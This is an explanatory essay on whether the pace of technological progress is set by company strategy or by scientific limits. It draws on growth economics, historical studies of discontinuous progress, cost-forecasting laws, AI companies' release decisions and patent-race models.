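# Is the pace of technological progress set by corporate strategy or by scientific limits?

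## What would it mean for companies, or for science, to set the pace?

The pace of technological progress is how quickly the best available products, such as machines, medicines and software, get better. Most people notice it when a new phone comes out each year with a slightly better camera and a slightly faster processor. Some buyers suspect that companies could sell something much better but choose to release improvements gradually. Others reply that companies already sell about the best they can make, and that improvement is hard.

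The suspicion that companies hold back better products has some commercial logic. RIT Reporter's *Same Old Song and Dance*, an article in a university student magazine, describes small yearly steps as a safe and effective strategy, because a customer who liked the last phone will probably accept one that is the same but better. According to Scientific American, new features are the one big tool technology companies have for getting people to buy again. Neither point shows that companies are withholding a better phone. A company that needs something new to sell every year has a reason to save part of a big advance for later, but also a reason to release whatever it has now.

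The usual reply, given by a writer for the trade site PhoneArena, is that if Samsung could make a phone far better than the iPhone, it would release it and take millions of customers. Apple once sold much the same phone two years running and then had to explain poor results to its investors, an outcome it is unlikely to have planned. This argument depends heavily on competition, and the writer concedes that companies in other industries have coasted for a while.

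### Four events

People disagree partly because they treat four different events as one. A technology becomes possible when existing knowledge and skill are enough to make it. Then someone builds a working version, a company releases it, and people come to use it widely. Centuries can pass between one of these events and the next without any company causing the delay.

Steam power is the standard example. The economist Robert Heilbroner recalls in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) that Hero of Alexandria built a steam engine in antiquity, but it was an expensive toy. An engine that produced power economically needed large iron cylinders cast with tolerable accuracy, and in the eighteenth century James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder. So when the steam engine became possible depends on how good an engine one means. Heilbroner also notes that the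 hand-mill fell well short of what medieval people already knew, so the technology in use can lag far behind the available knowledge.

For artificial intelligence (AI), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from the legal reviews journal Jotwell, a new language model is the invention, a legal research tool built on it is the innovation, and the tool's adoption by large numbers of law firms is the diffusion. Diffusion can be slow even for a product that is free to try. Narayanan cites estimates that when perhaps 40% of American adults used generative AI, it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. He adds that use feeds back into invention because some systems improve only by operating in the real world, which is why self-driving cars took decades.

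The complaint that a company "held back" a phone and the reply that "the science is slow" can both be right, because they usually refer to different periods. The complaint is usually about the wait between building the phone and releasing it, while the reply is about how long the phone took to become possible.

### Two relations

The economics of growth offers a simple way to sort the causes that act before release:

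*rate of improvement = research productivity × research effort*, or *g = α × S*

Here *g* is the growth rate of whatever one is measuring, in percent a year. *S* is research effort, which economists often express as an effective number of researchers. *α* is research productivity, the growth per unit of effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) use this equation in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* to study both whole economies and single products.

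Nature mostly affects *α*, because each researcher achieves less when the remaining problems are harder. Budgets affect *S*. Suppose 1,000 engineers improve a battery by 10% a year. If the problems become twice as hard and the company hires another 1,000 engineers, the battery still improves by 10% a year, and customers notice no change. Similarly, the number of transistors on a computer chip has grown steadily by about 35% a year, while the research workforce has become many times larger than it was in the early 1970s.

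Growth equals research effort times research productivity by definition, because Bloom and colleagues calculate productivity by dividing growth by effort. The equation separates causes that change effort from causes that change productivity, but it doesn't show that any of them is real. The separation is also imperfect, because a change in effort may itself change productivity. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity in semiconductors may have fallen so fast because effort rose so fast, with more researchers using up the easier ideas sooner.

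In *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, Schmookler (1962) argued that existing knowledge determines which inventions people can conceive, but not which ones they pursue or how long they take to make them. He hypothesized that expected costs and benefits mostly determine both. He compared patents, investment and share prices for American railroads over roughly a century and found that their long swings matched. Share prices reached their all-time high in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. Because patents generally changed direction one to three years after investment did, he doubted that waves of invention had caused the waves of investment. Schmookler called his findings tentative, and patent counts are a better guide to where inventors put their effort than to how much trains improved. Still, the findings show one way companies could set the pace without hiding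 existing inventions, which is to spend less on research so that a better product is never developed.

Hiding a finished product is a different matter, and it needs a different relation. Call the best performance anyone has achieved, public or not, the *laboratory frontier*, and the best performance that customers or the public can use the *public frontier*. The *release lag* is the time between a working version existing inside a company and its general release. Then:

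*P(t) = L(t − d)*

*P(t)* is the public frontier at time *t*, *L* is the laboratory frontier, and *d* is the release lag. The public has at time *t* what the laboratory had at time *t* − *d*.

A constant lag between the laboratory and the market delays what the public gets but doesn't change how fast it improves. If the laboratory improves by 20% a year and the lag is always six months, the products customers can buy are always about 9% behind, but they also improve by 20% a year. The public rate differs from the laboratory rate only while the lag is changing. If the lag grows from six months to twelve over one year, customers receive only six months of laboratory progress in that year, a gain of about 9.5%. If the lag then stays at twelve months, the annual gain returns to 20%. In general, the public rate equals the laboratory rate multiplied by (1 − *d′*), where *d′* is the number of years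 by which the lag grows each year.

This is a problem for the strong form of the suspicion. To keep public progress at half the laboratory's speed, a company would have to lengthen its lag by six months every year. After a decade, the product on sale would match what the laboratory had more than five years earlier, and the stock of unreleased technology would still be growing. Delaying a product for a while is far easier than permanently halving the rate of progress this way. A company could instead cut its research budget, but then it would have no hidden stock, and the slowdown would be in *S*.

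### The AI vocabulary

Much of the recent evidence comes from AI companies, so a few terms need defining. A *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, that are adjusted during training. In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts, and *perplexity* is the same score on another scale; lower is better on both. In a later stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. Anthropic's chief science officer explains that this is where the model learns to write code, solve science problems and act as a helpful assistant (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes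 the later techniques as drawing out abilities that pretraining has already created. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

*Frontier companies*, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable models. Most sell access over the internet and keep the weights to themselves. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. Even an open-weight model may be released in stages. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording four milestones for each model: announcement, access through the developer's own servers, publication of the weights, and actual use by a given group. The Chinese company Moonshot announced its model Kimi K3 and opened access to it on July 16, 2026. It published the weights eleven days later but recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run them, so most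 people who could download the model could not run it themselves.

These terms distinguish two kinds of company decision. Anthropic announced both on November 30, 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, which moves its part of the laboratory frontier, and had paused the general release of new advanced models, which lengthens the release lag.

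Some AI models also never leave the laboratory, so the public frontier is not always a late copy of the laboratory frontier. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to train a large model, keep it private, and sell cheaper models trained to imitate it. In that case, it makes sense to measure the lag as the time it takes for any public model to match the hidden one on a given test.

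A company's release decisions also affect the laboratory frontier. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as upstream of release, because a company can use its best unreleased model to help develop the next one. Anthropic did something like this in August 2026 with a system it called Model 2. According to Xataka's *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos*, the system was stronger than the company's Mythos 5, and staff used it heavily for programming and generating data while the public had no access. Withholding a model might therefore speed up its owner's progress while slowing everyone who would have built on it.

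A lag can also have causes that are neither scientific nor strategic. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), and the company said it spent that time on safety research, risk assessment and further development. Whether OpenAI was holding back a finished product depends on whether one counts a model as finished before that work is done. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not offering models better than GPT-5 because "we don't have the capacity", meaning computers (Fortune (2025)).

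### The counterfactual test

Because many causes can delay a technology at once, the useful question is how much earlier it would have arrived if the company had chosen differently or if the science had been easier. The answer can differ for building the technology and for releasing it.

The test is closely tied to the idea of a *binding constraint*, the factor that would speed up progress if it were relaxed, when relaxing the others would not. If Watt and Boulton already understood steam well enough but could not get a cylinder to fit, they would have gained a great deal from a better way of making cylinders and little from a better theory of steam. Once the cylinders fit, another factor becomes the binding constraint.

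Delays from different causes therefore can't simply be added together. Suppose a company finishes a model in March, will have the computers to serve it in June, and decides to wait until September. The decision accounts for only three of the six months, because customers couldn't have had the model before June anyway. If a rival releases an equally good model in July, the public frontier moves then, and the decision has delayed it by only one month.

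How much one company can slow progress depends on how close its rivals are. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, one company alone can usually hold back the public frontier by months at most. Several companies waiting together could hold it back longer, and so could a leader whose releases its rivals learn from.

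The test's weakness is that nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened, and outsiders often cannot even see the original plan. On Anthropic's delay, the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the November date and that the company's own documents are the only source for both the plan and the change. The post still accepts that something was delayed, because the company had also disclosed a delay in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

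A different choice might also have led to different technology. Clancy, in an essay on replaying the history of technology, presents the case that small changes can send invention down very different paths, then argues that it goes too far. The question of how much earlier a technology could have arrived can reasonably be answered where he is right about those limits, but where paths do diverge, the company's choice changed what people got as well as when they got it.

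### Why steady improvement fits both explanations

Heilbroner observed that most technological advances look incremental in retrospect, and that nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. He took this as a sign, though well short of proof, that knowledge determines the order in which technologies arrive. This is reasonable evidence about that order over centuries, but it can't show whether a company held back a better phone for two years.

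Both explanations predict a smooth curve of progress over a period of years. A battery maker whose laboratory improves its product by 5% a year might sell each improvement as soon as it is made. A competitor might find a 28% improvement all at once and release it at 5% a year for five years. Customers of the two companies would see the same curve. A third company could also produce that curve by spending more and more on research as its problems got harder.

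Technology can improve smoothly even when no company is selling a new version each year. The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden leaps in many technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) reports no leap worth more than ten years of earlier progress in the energies that particle accelerators reach, and accelerators are not sold in yearly models. Steady improvement alone therefore does not show that marketing sets the pace, though phone makers may still hold something back.

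Telling the battery makers apart would require dated prototypes or test results from inside their laboratories, or a rival whose product arrived well ahead of the schedule. A sudden improvement in the products on sale would be just as ambiguous on its own, since it could come from a recent discovery or from a company releasing technology it had held back.

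## Does technology advance in small steps or in jumps?

Smooth progress is consistent with both corporate strategy and scientific limits, so sudden progress may be more informative. When a technology moves far ahead of its trend, something probably changed shortly before, and the historical record may show whether it was a discovery, a budget or somebody's decision. A long run of small yearly improvements would look suspicious if most progress came in jumps, but if jumps are rare, we should expect small improvements even from a phone maker that isn't holding any back.

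### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts began looking for such jumps in about 2015. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers gathered around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. For each technology they took up, they looked for a measure with usable historical data, such as the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day. They left about fifty of the suggestions unexamined or unfinished.

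The team calls a jump a *discontinuity* and measures it by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year, and a new version now reaches 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the jump is worth 95 years. The team recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred "large". It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that the new data point clearly broke with the earlier trend.

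Because the method subtracts the elapsed years, it records no jump if a technology stands still for a century and then makes up the whole century's progress at once. It would also miss a company that held back its improvements for a decade and then released them together. The investigation is therefore good evidence about advances beyond the trend but almost no evidence about whether companies hoard improvements. AI Impacts also excludes measures that start from zero, because otherwise the first scooter of a new brand would count as infinitely many years of progress.

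AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. It found a jump equal to at least ten years of progress in 20 of the trends, and a large, robust jump in 12. In total, 63 events produced 88 jumps, but only ten events produced the large, robust ones, which on average accounted for about 14% of the progress in a trend. The other 86% included steady improvement, smaller jumps, and some large jumps that stood out less clearly from a noisy record.

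The ten events, with AI Impacts' estimates of their size, were:

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
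| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
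| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

### What the count depends on

AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends. The team looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so a random sample would presumably contain fewer jumps. The bound is loose partly because the team studied some trends only for short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

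How often technology appears to jump depends heavily on what is measured. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that 16 trends in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. A jump in one feature may be worth little overall. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power for their weight, but they were not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. Only three of the trends came close to measuring overall value for money, and none of those three showed a jump, though their data were especially poor.

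The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier points. In the 600-unit example, the old rate of 2 units a year could equally be growth of a third of a percent a year. Compound growth at that rate would take about 86 years to get from 600 to 800, so the jump shrinks from 95 years to 81. The team normally chose between a straight line and an exponential curve, but ten trends looked linear at some times and exponential at others. All ten had jumps, while trends that kept a consistent shape were only about half as likely to have any. This suggests that some of the jumps appear only because the curve fits the earlier points badly.

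The *Great Eastern*, a giant British steamship, is the extreme case of a jump, but the size of the jump depends on the trend used to measure it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares the ship with the largest ships of the Royal Navy because it lacks a long record of civilian ships. Against an exponential trend, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead by cargo capacity and 407 by weight. However, naval ships had been growing faster than exponentially, roughly along a hyperbola, a curve that rises toward infinity as it nears a fixed date. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years ahead by cargo capacity, and the naval ships showed no jumps of ten years or more.

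The smaller figure is not clearly right. The hyperbola reached infinity in about 1869, so on that curve no ship launched in 1858 could have been more than 11 years early, whatever its size. Real ships also soon stopped following the curve. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress*, a separate study, measured the same ship by length and found that other ships took 41 years to catch up. The *Great Eastern* was far larger than any other ship afloat, but no single number of years measures its lead.

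Sempere later tried to avoid favouring technologies that were likely to have jumped by taking 50 from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He judged each from his own reading, without requiring numerical data. He thought 19 had shown a jump and 13 might have, and he called 12 of the jumps big, or 24% of the list. He guessed that a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and so put the chance that a technology ever makes a large, robust jump at roughly 10%. Technologies that did have a big jump took an average of 88 years to do so, counted from 1750 or from the technology's beginnings if those came later, which implies a chance of about 1% a year for those technologies.

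Sempere's list is a fairer sample, but he probably counts too many technologies as big jumps. AI Impacts had measured eight of the technologies on his list and found jumps in three, whereas Sempere rated seven as plausible big jumps. Eight cases are too few to correct his estimate with any confidence. His 10% is still compatible with AI Impacts' 32% of trends, because his list was broad and AI Impacts' list was of technologies suspected of having jumped.

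### What set off the jumps

Two of the ten events followed discoveries in physics. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives, weight for weight, had increased from roughly half that of TNT to roughly twice. The early nuclear bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT because they released energy from the atomic nucleus. No explosives company could have sold such a bomb in 1900 at any price, so science set the earliest possible date. After the discovery of nuclear fission, government decisions also mattered a great deal. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that developed the bomb, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and Grace presumes that this was a sharp increase over earlier spending on explosives research. She adds that people seem to have understood the possibility only when a huge effort was already worthwhile, which left no long period of small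 projects in which power could have increased gradually.

Money played a smaller part in the discovery of the 1987 superconductor. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Researchers had slowly raised the record for that temperature since 1911, and physicists took a 1957 theory to mean that no material would superconduct above about 30 kelvin, or −243 °C. In 1986, two researchers who had given up on the usual metal alloys found a ceramic that worked at around that limit. A similar ceramic passed 90 kelvin the next year, and by 1988 the record was around 125 kelvin. Nothing in Grace's account suggests that anyone had hidden a better material. But researchers may have been searching among the wrong materials, and choosing to try ceramics earlier could have brought the discovery forward.

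The Atlantic flight of 1919 needed no comparable discovery. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but none could compete for the record until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger liners, so the record reflected sixteen years of gradual improvement in a single day. Intercontinental missiles produced a similar jump. An unpowered projectile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to make it was bound to beat every aircraft easily. Grace points out that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump.

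In both cases the machines improved step by step, and progress looked sudden because of how it was measured. The same effect can mislead customers. A device that improves in the laboratory for fifteen years before it is good enough to sell will look, when it goes on sale, as though someone had been holding it back.

The second telegraph cable is the clearest example of funding affecting when a technology arrived. The 1858 cable failed after about a month, and there was no working replacement until 1866. Grace attributes most of the delay to lack of support. The public had lost confidence, and Cyrus Field, the businessman behind the project, could not raise the money until 1864. The last year of delay had a technical cause, because the 1865 cable snapped after the ship had laid more than a thousand miles of it, and Field had to start another company. With more patient investors, a cable might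 have been working several years earlier, though an attempt in 1859 might have failed like the first.

Both the *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun were built because somebody paid for what others did not want. The *Great Eastern* drew on recent advances in iron construction, but the ship existed largely because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea. It never filled its holds and lost money for years. By many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years, and since Brunel had shown that it was possible, the obstacle was probably a lack of demand. The German army's Paris Gun sent shells about 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile. The army wanted to frighten Parisians, and it accepted small shells, poor accuracy and a barrel that wore out quickly. Grace suggests that a gun like this may have been feasible for some time without being worth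 building.

These three cases support one version of the claim that strategy sets the pace. Engineers can often make something far beyond the current record, but it does not exist because nobody will pay for it. The public has less reason to object to this than to a company withholding a product, at least when the record-breaker is a ship that loses money.

Some of the ten have mixed or uncertain causes. The George Washington Bridge joined New York and New Jersey at an unusually busy crossing, so a very long span was worth the expense, but a new theory of bridge design also let its engineers omit the usual stiffening. The Egyptians went from the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser to a 146.5-metre pyramid in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years. Ignorance alone probably didn't hold builders back for so long.

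None of the ten stories is about a company releasing something it had kept to itself. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method would miss most such releases and several of the events were military projects or public works.

Many of the jumps also began a faster trend. Grace noticed a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The superconducting temperature record, for example, had been rising by about 0.4 kelvin a year and then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The pattern would explain several cases, because when progress speeds up, the first result at the new rate looks like a leap compared with the old one.

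### The AI cases

AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate in either of the two AI trends it examined. AlexNet, a program that greatly improved the automatic labelling of photographs in 2012, was only a few years ahead of earlier entries in the same competition. That trend covered only two years, so it is a poor basis for extrapolation. The chess record, which runs from 1984 to 2018, is much better. The rating of the best program rose so smoothly over that period that a point four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace.

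Two trends are a small sample, and both end before today's large language models. Ten years is also a high threshold in a fast-moving field. If a system's performance doubles every year, a three-year jump makes it eight times better at once, but AI Impacts would not record it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), uses Grace's findings to argue that large jumps are rare in fields where many people are already working hard to improve the result. The reason it gives is that when overall progress is the sum of many contributions that can substitute for one another, a breakthrough in one is diluted by the rest. Grace had left open whether trends that people care about jump less, so the historical evidence is consistent with this argument but doesn't establish it.

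The paper distinguishes jumps over time from jumps for a given amount of input. If spending suddenly rises tenfold, performance may jump even though each dollar buys no more than before. In the growth equation, this is a jump in research effort without a jump in research productivity. The Manhattan Project was partly a jump of this kind, which depends on someone deciding to fund it.

### Smaller steps, seen up close

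A trend with no ten-year jumps can still be uneven from one year to the next. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used about 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components to follow 29 capabilities, such as the speed of memory chips. They defined the frontier by roughly the best 1% of each year's products and counted a gain of more than about 26% over the previous frontier as an advance. Most episodes of advance (77.8%) lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year accounted for 79.3% of the total gain on average.

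The second figure somewhat exaggerates the unevenness, because every window starts with a year chosen for its big gain. But the general pattern agrees with earlier work that M'Hamdi and Jeong cite. A 2005 study by Sood and Tellis of 14 technologies in four markets found that performance tended to rise in steps, with little improvement in between.

This does not conflict with AI Impacts, because the steps are much smaller. For a component that improves by 5% a year, a 26% gain is less than five years' progress. A capability could advance in steps of this size for decades without a ten-year jump.

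Catalogues record what is on sale, so these steps could be either recent discoveries or improvements that companies had saved up. M'Hamdi and Jeong provide some indirect evidence about which. For a larger set of 204 capabilities, they tested whether market information, including competition among manufacturers, helped predict the next advance. It did not improve on forecasts based on the frontier's own history. One might expect it to help if companies timed their releases mainly by watching competitors, but the data lacked prices and sales, which companies would probably look at first.

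### How predictable is the trend?

Research on costs gives the best evidence for steadiness over longer periods. It mostly tests two rules. *Moore's law*, in its general form, holds that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. (The original concerned the number of transistors on a chip, which kept growing only because the industry kept adding researchers.) *Wright's law*, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production, holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. In symbols:

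*Moore: C = A e^(−mt)*

*Wright: C = B x^(−w)*

*C* is the cost of one unit, *t* is time and *x* is cumulative production. *A* and *B* set the starting level, while *m* and *w* set how fast costs fall.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They made forecasts using only the data available at a past date, then compared them with what happened. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. Errors were larger for forecasts further ahead, with the square root of the logarithmic error rising by about 2.5% a year. From data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

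Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large such errors ought to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend, meaning that it falls by an average amount each year plus or minus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. In the simplest version, the expected squared error of a forecast *τ* years ahead, based on *m* past yearly changes, is proportional to

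*τ + τ²/m*

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from estimating the trend on limited data. With five past changes, the expression equals 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 100 for one twenty years ahead. The typical error is proportional to the square root of the expression, so it is about three times as large at twenty years as at five.

They checked this against more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but were larger than its simplest version allows because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Trends did sometimes break, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. Progress was slightly slower than forecast on horizons beyond about eleven years.

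The sample is somewhat biased towards steady progress. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Average costs across an industry are also probably smoother than records set by a single ship or gun. The work still shows that once a technology has been improving for some years, its recent rate of improvement is a fairly good guide to its rate over the next several years.

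Technological progress can be predictable without its rate being fixed by nature. Nagy and colleagues point out that under Moore's law, progress depends only on time, so no decision about research or production could change it. Under Wright's law, making more units brings costs down sooner, so a company could slow progress by producing less and a government could speed it up by buying more. The two laws forecast almost equally well, even though they have very different implications for who sets the pace.

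Wright's law and Moore's law predict costs about equally well because production usually grows exponentially. Suppose that cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. Then the cost falls by about 7% a year, which is the steady exponential decline that Moore's law predicts. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found that the two laws also performed about equally well across 51 products. They explain that Wright's law could predict clearly better only if production grew irregularly, which it rarely does. Falling costs may also increase production, since a cheaper product sells more. They also cite research on technologies that improved considerably before anyone was making many of them, which counts against the idea that production drives progress.

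Solar power may eventually help to distinguish Moore's law from Wright's law. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, report that the cost of solar modules has fallen by about 12% a year since 1990, while the cost of wind turbines has fallen by only 4% a year and the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen at all. If solar and wind kept growing at their present rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth must slow before then. Once growth slows, the two laws' forecasts diverge, and by 2050 a megawatt-hour of solar electricity would cost about $8 under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's. Baumgärtner and Farmer consider this gap small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts.

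## When does it pay a company to hold back a better product?

If Wright's law is right, a company can slow its own technology down by producing less. To judge whether it would profit from doing so, economists compare what it would earn with an innovation and without one. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, calls the difference the incentive to innovate. He surveys the theory and finds many clear predictions that conflict, partly because the models make different assumptions about rivals.

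### The monopolist's old profits

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared two inventors of a cheaper way to make the same product. One is a monopolist that nobody else can challenge, and the other is an outsider who licenses the invention to competing firms. If the invention raises the monopolist's profit from *P* to *P′*, the monopolist gains only *P′ − P*. The outsider has no old profits to give up and, if the cost saving is large enough, can collect all of *P′* in royalties.

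Suppose customers buy 100 − *p* units at a price of *p*, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist would charge 80, sell 20 units and earn 400. If an invention cut the cost to 10, the monopolist would charge 55, sell 45 units and earn 2,025, a gain of 1,625. An outsider with the same invention would gain the full 2,025. The gap is proportionally wider for small inventions. If the cost fell only to 59, the outsider could collect a royalty of 1 on each of the 40 units that competing firms would sell, while the monopolist would gain about 20.

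Economists call this the *replacement effect*, because the monopolist's new profits partly replace its old ones. Most managers would recognise it in the form of *cannibalisation*, where a firm's new product takes sales from its old one. A secure monopolist therefore has less reason to invent, although it will still do so when the extra profit covers the cost. Arrow also expected too little invention under competition, since even the outsider cannot collect all the benefit of a major invention that brings prices down.

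Few technology companies are as secure as this monopolist. Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent for its market. He thought a firm was closer to the competitive case if its monopoly rested on an earlier invention and newcomers could challenge it. His result also concerns inventions that lower production costs. For new products, *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that the monopolist may have the stronger incentive if the new product is better than the old one and it can sell both. It can then charge keen customers more for the new product and keep selling the old one to the rest. A phone maker limits cannibalisation like this when it keeps last year's model on sale at a lower price.

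### When a rival might launch first

Suppose an *incumbent*, a firm already selling in the market, has a product whose future profits are worth 100 today. A better product would raise that to 130, but launching it would cost 50. A rival could also launch the better product for 50. If it did, the incumbent's business would be worth 40 and the rival would earn 60 before paying for the launch. The incumbent's choices are then worth:

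| | Incumbent waits | Incumbent launches |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 100 | 80 |
| A rival will launch if the incumbent doesn't | 40 | 80 |

With no rival, launching brings in an extra 30 and costs 50, so the incumbent waits. With the rival, launching first leaves the incumbent 90 better off before the same cost of 50, so it launches. But if the rival could earn only 45 from the new product, it would not spend 50 to launch it, and the incumbent could keep waiting.

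*Preemption* means launching or inventing early to stop a rival from doing so first. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that a monopolist will often preempt a newcomer by outbidding it for a patent, because one firm that controls a market usually earns more than two competing firms would together. In the example, the incumbent would pay up to 90 to be first and the rival only 60.

Preemption doesn't always bring the better product to customers. Norbäck, Olofsson and Persson (2020) point out that Gilbert and Newbery's incumbent may develop a patent only to keep others out, and never use it. Suppose that 15 of the 50 pays for developing and patenting the product and 35 for launching it. The incumbent is left with 85 if it only patents the product and 80 if it also launches it, so it shelves the product. Shelving it works only if the patent keeps every rival out, and Gilbert cites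 several studies that found patents give little protection in many industries.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the original argument implicitly assumed patents could not be sold. If firms can sell their patents, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the race to invent, but customers still might not get the product. In the example, a rival that held the patent could earn 60 by spending 35 on a launch, so the patent would be worth 25 to it. The patent would be worth 60 to the incumbent, which would have 100 with it and 40 without it. Unless competition law prevented the sale, the incumbent could buy the patent and shelve it.

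### When nobody knows who will succeed

Gilbert and Newbery also assumed that whoever spends the most is certain to win the patent. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, treated success as a matter of chance and reached the opposite conclusion. In her model the incumbent invests less than the challenger and so wins the patent less than half the time.

An incumbent gains less than a challenger from a better product because the new product replaces earnings the incumbent could expect anyway. This is called the replacement effect. Suppose the winner takes a market worth 130 and the loser gets nothing. If the incumbent does no research and the challenger has an even chance of failing, the incumbent can still expect 50 from its old product. Success therefore gains the incumbent only 80, while the challenger, which starts with nothing, gains the full 130.

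Reinganum's result is strongest for inventions that make the old technology worthless. Gilbert notes that when the old product remains a close substitute for the new one, it is easy to construct examples in which the incumbent invests more than twice as fast as a newcomer. Etro finds in *Innovation by Leaders* that the incumbent has more reason to invest than any outsider if anyone can join the race and the incumbent can commit to a research budget in advance. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether incumbents innovate more or less than newcomers.

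A firm that is well ahead may also choose to put less effort into research. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* observes that in earlier models where research reliably produces results, a small lead can be enough to discourage rivals. Gilbert compares the leader to a boat that needs no extra sail as long as it can stop the others from passing. He also describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which the leader spends less and relies on the knowledge it has built up, which gives a follower the chance to catch up.

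### How long to wait

Most companies that have a better product will launch it eventually, so the practical choice is about timing. Suppose each month of delay is worth 2 to the incumbent, perhaps because it still has old stock to sell, and that it loses 90 if a rival launches first. Waiting another month pays if

*2 > 90 × the chance that a rival launches that month*

The chance has to be below about 2.2%. That sounds small, but over a year it adds up to a chance of about 24%.

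The loss of 90 applies to a company that has already spent the 50. A company that hasn't can save that money if a rival gets there first, so it loses only 40 and does better by waiting as long as the monthly chance of being beaten is below 5%. Holding back a finished product is therefore riskier than delaying the later stages of its development. This makes it less likely that a phone maker facing competition has a much better phone ready to sell and is holding it back.

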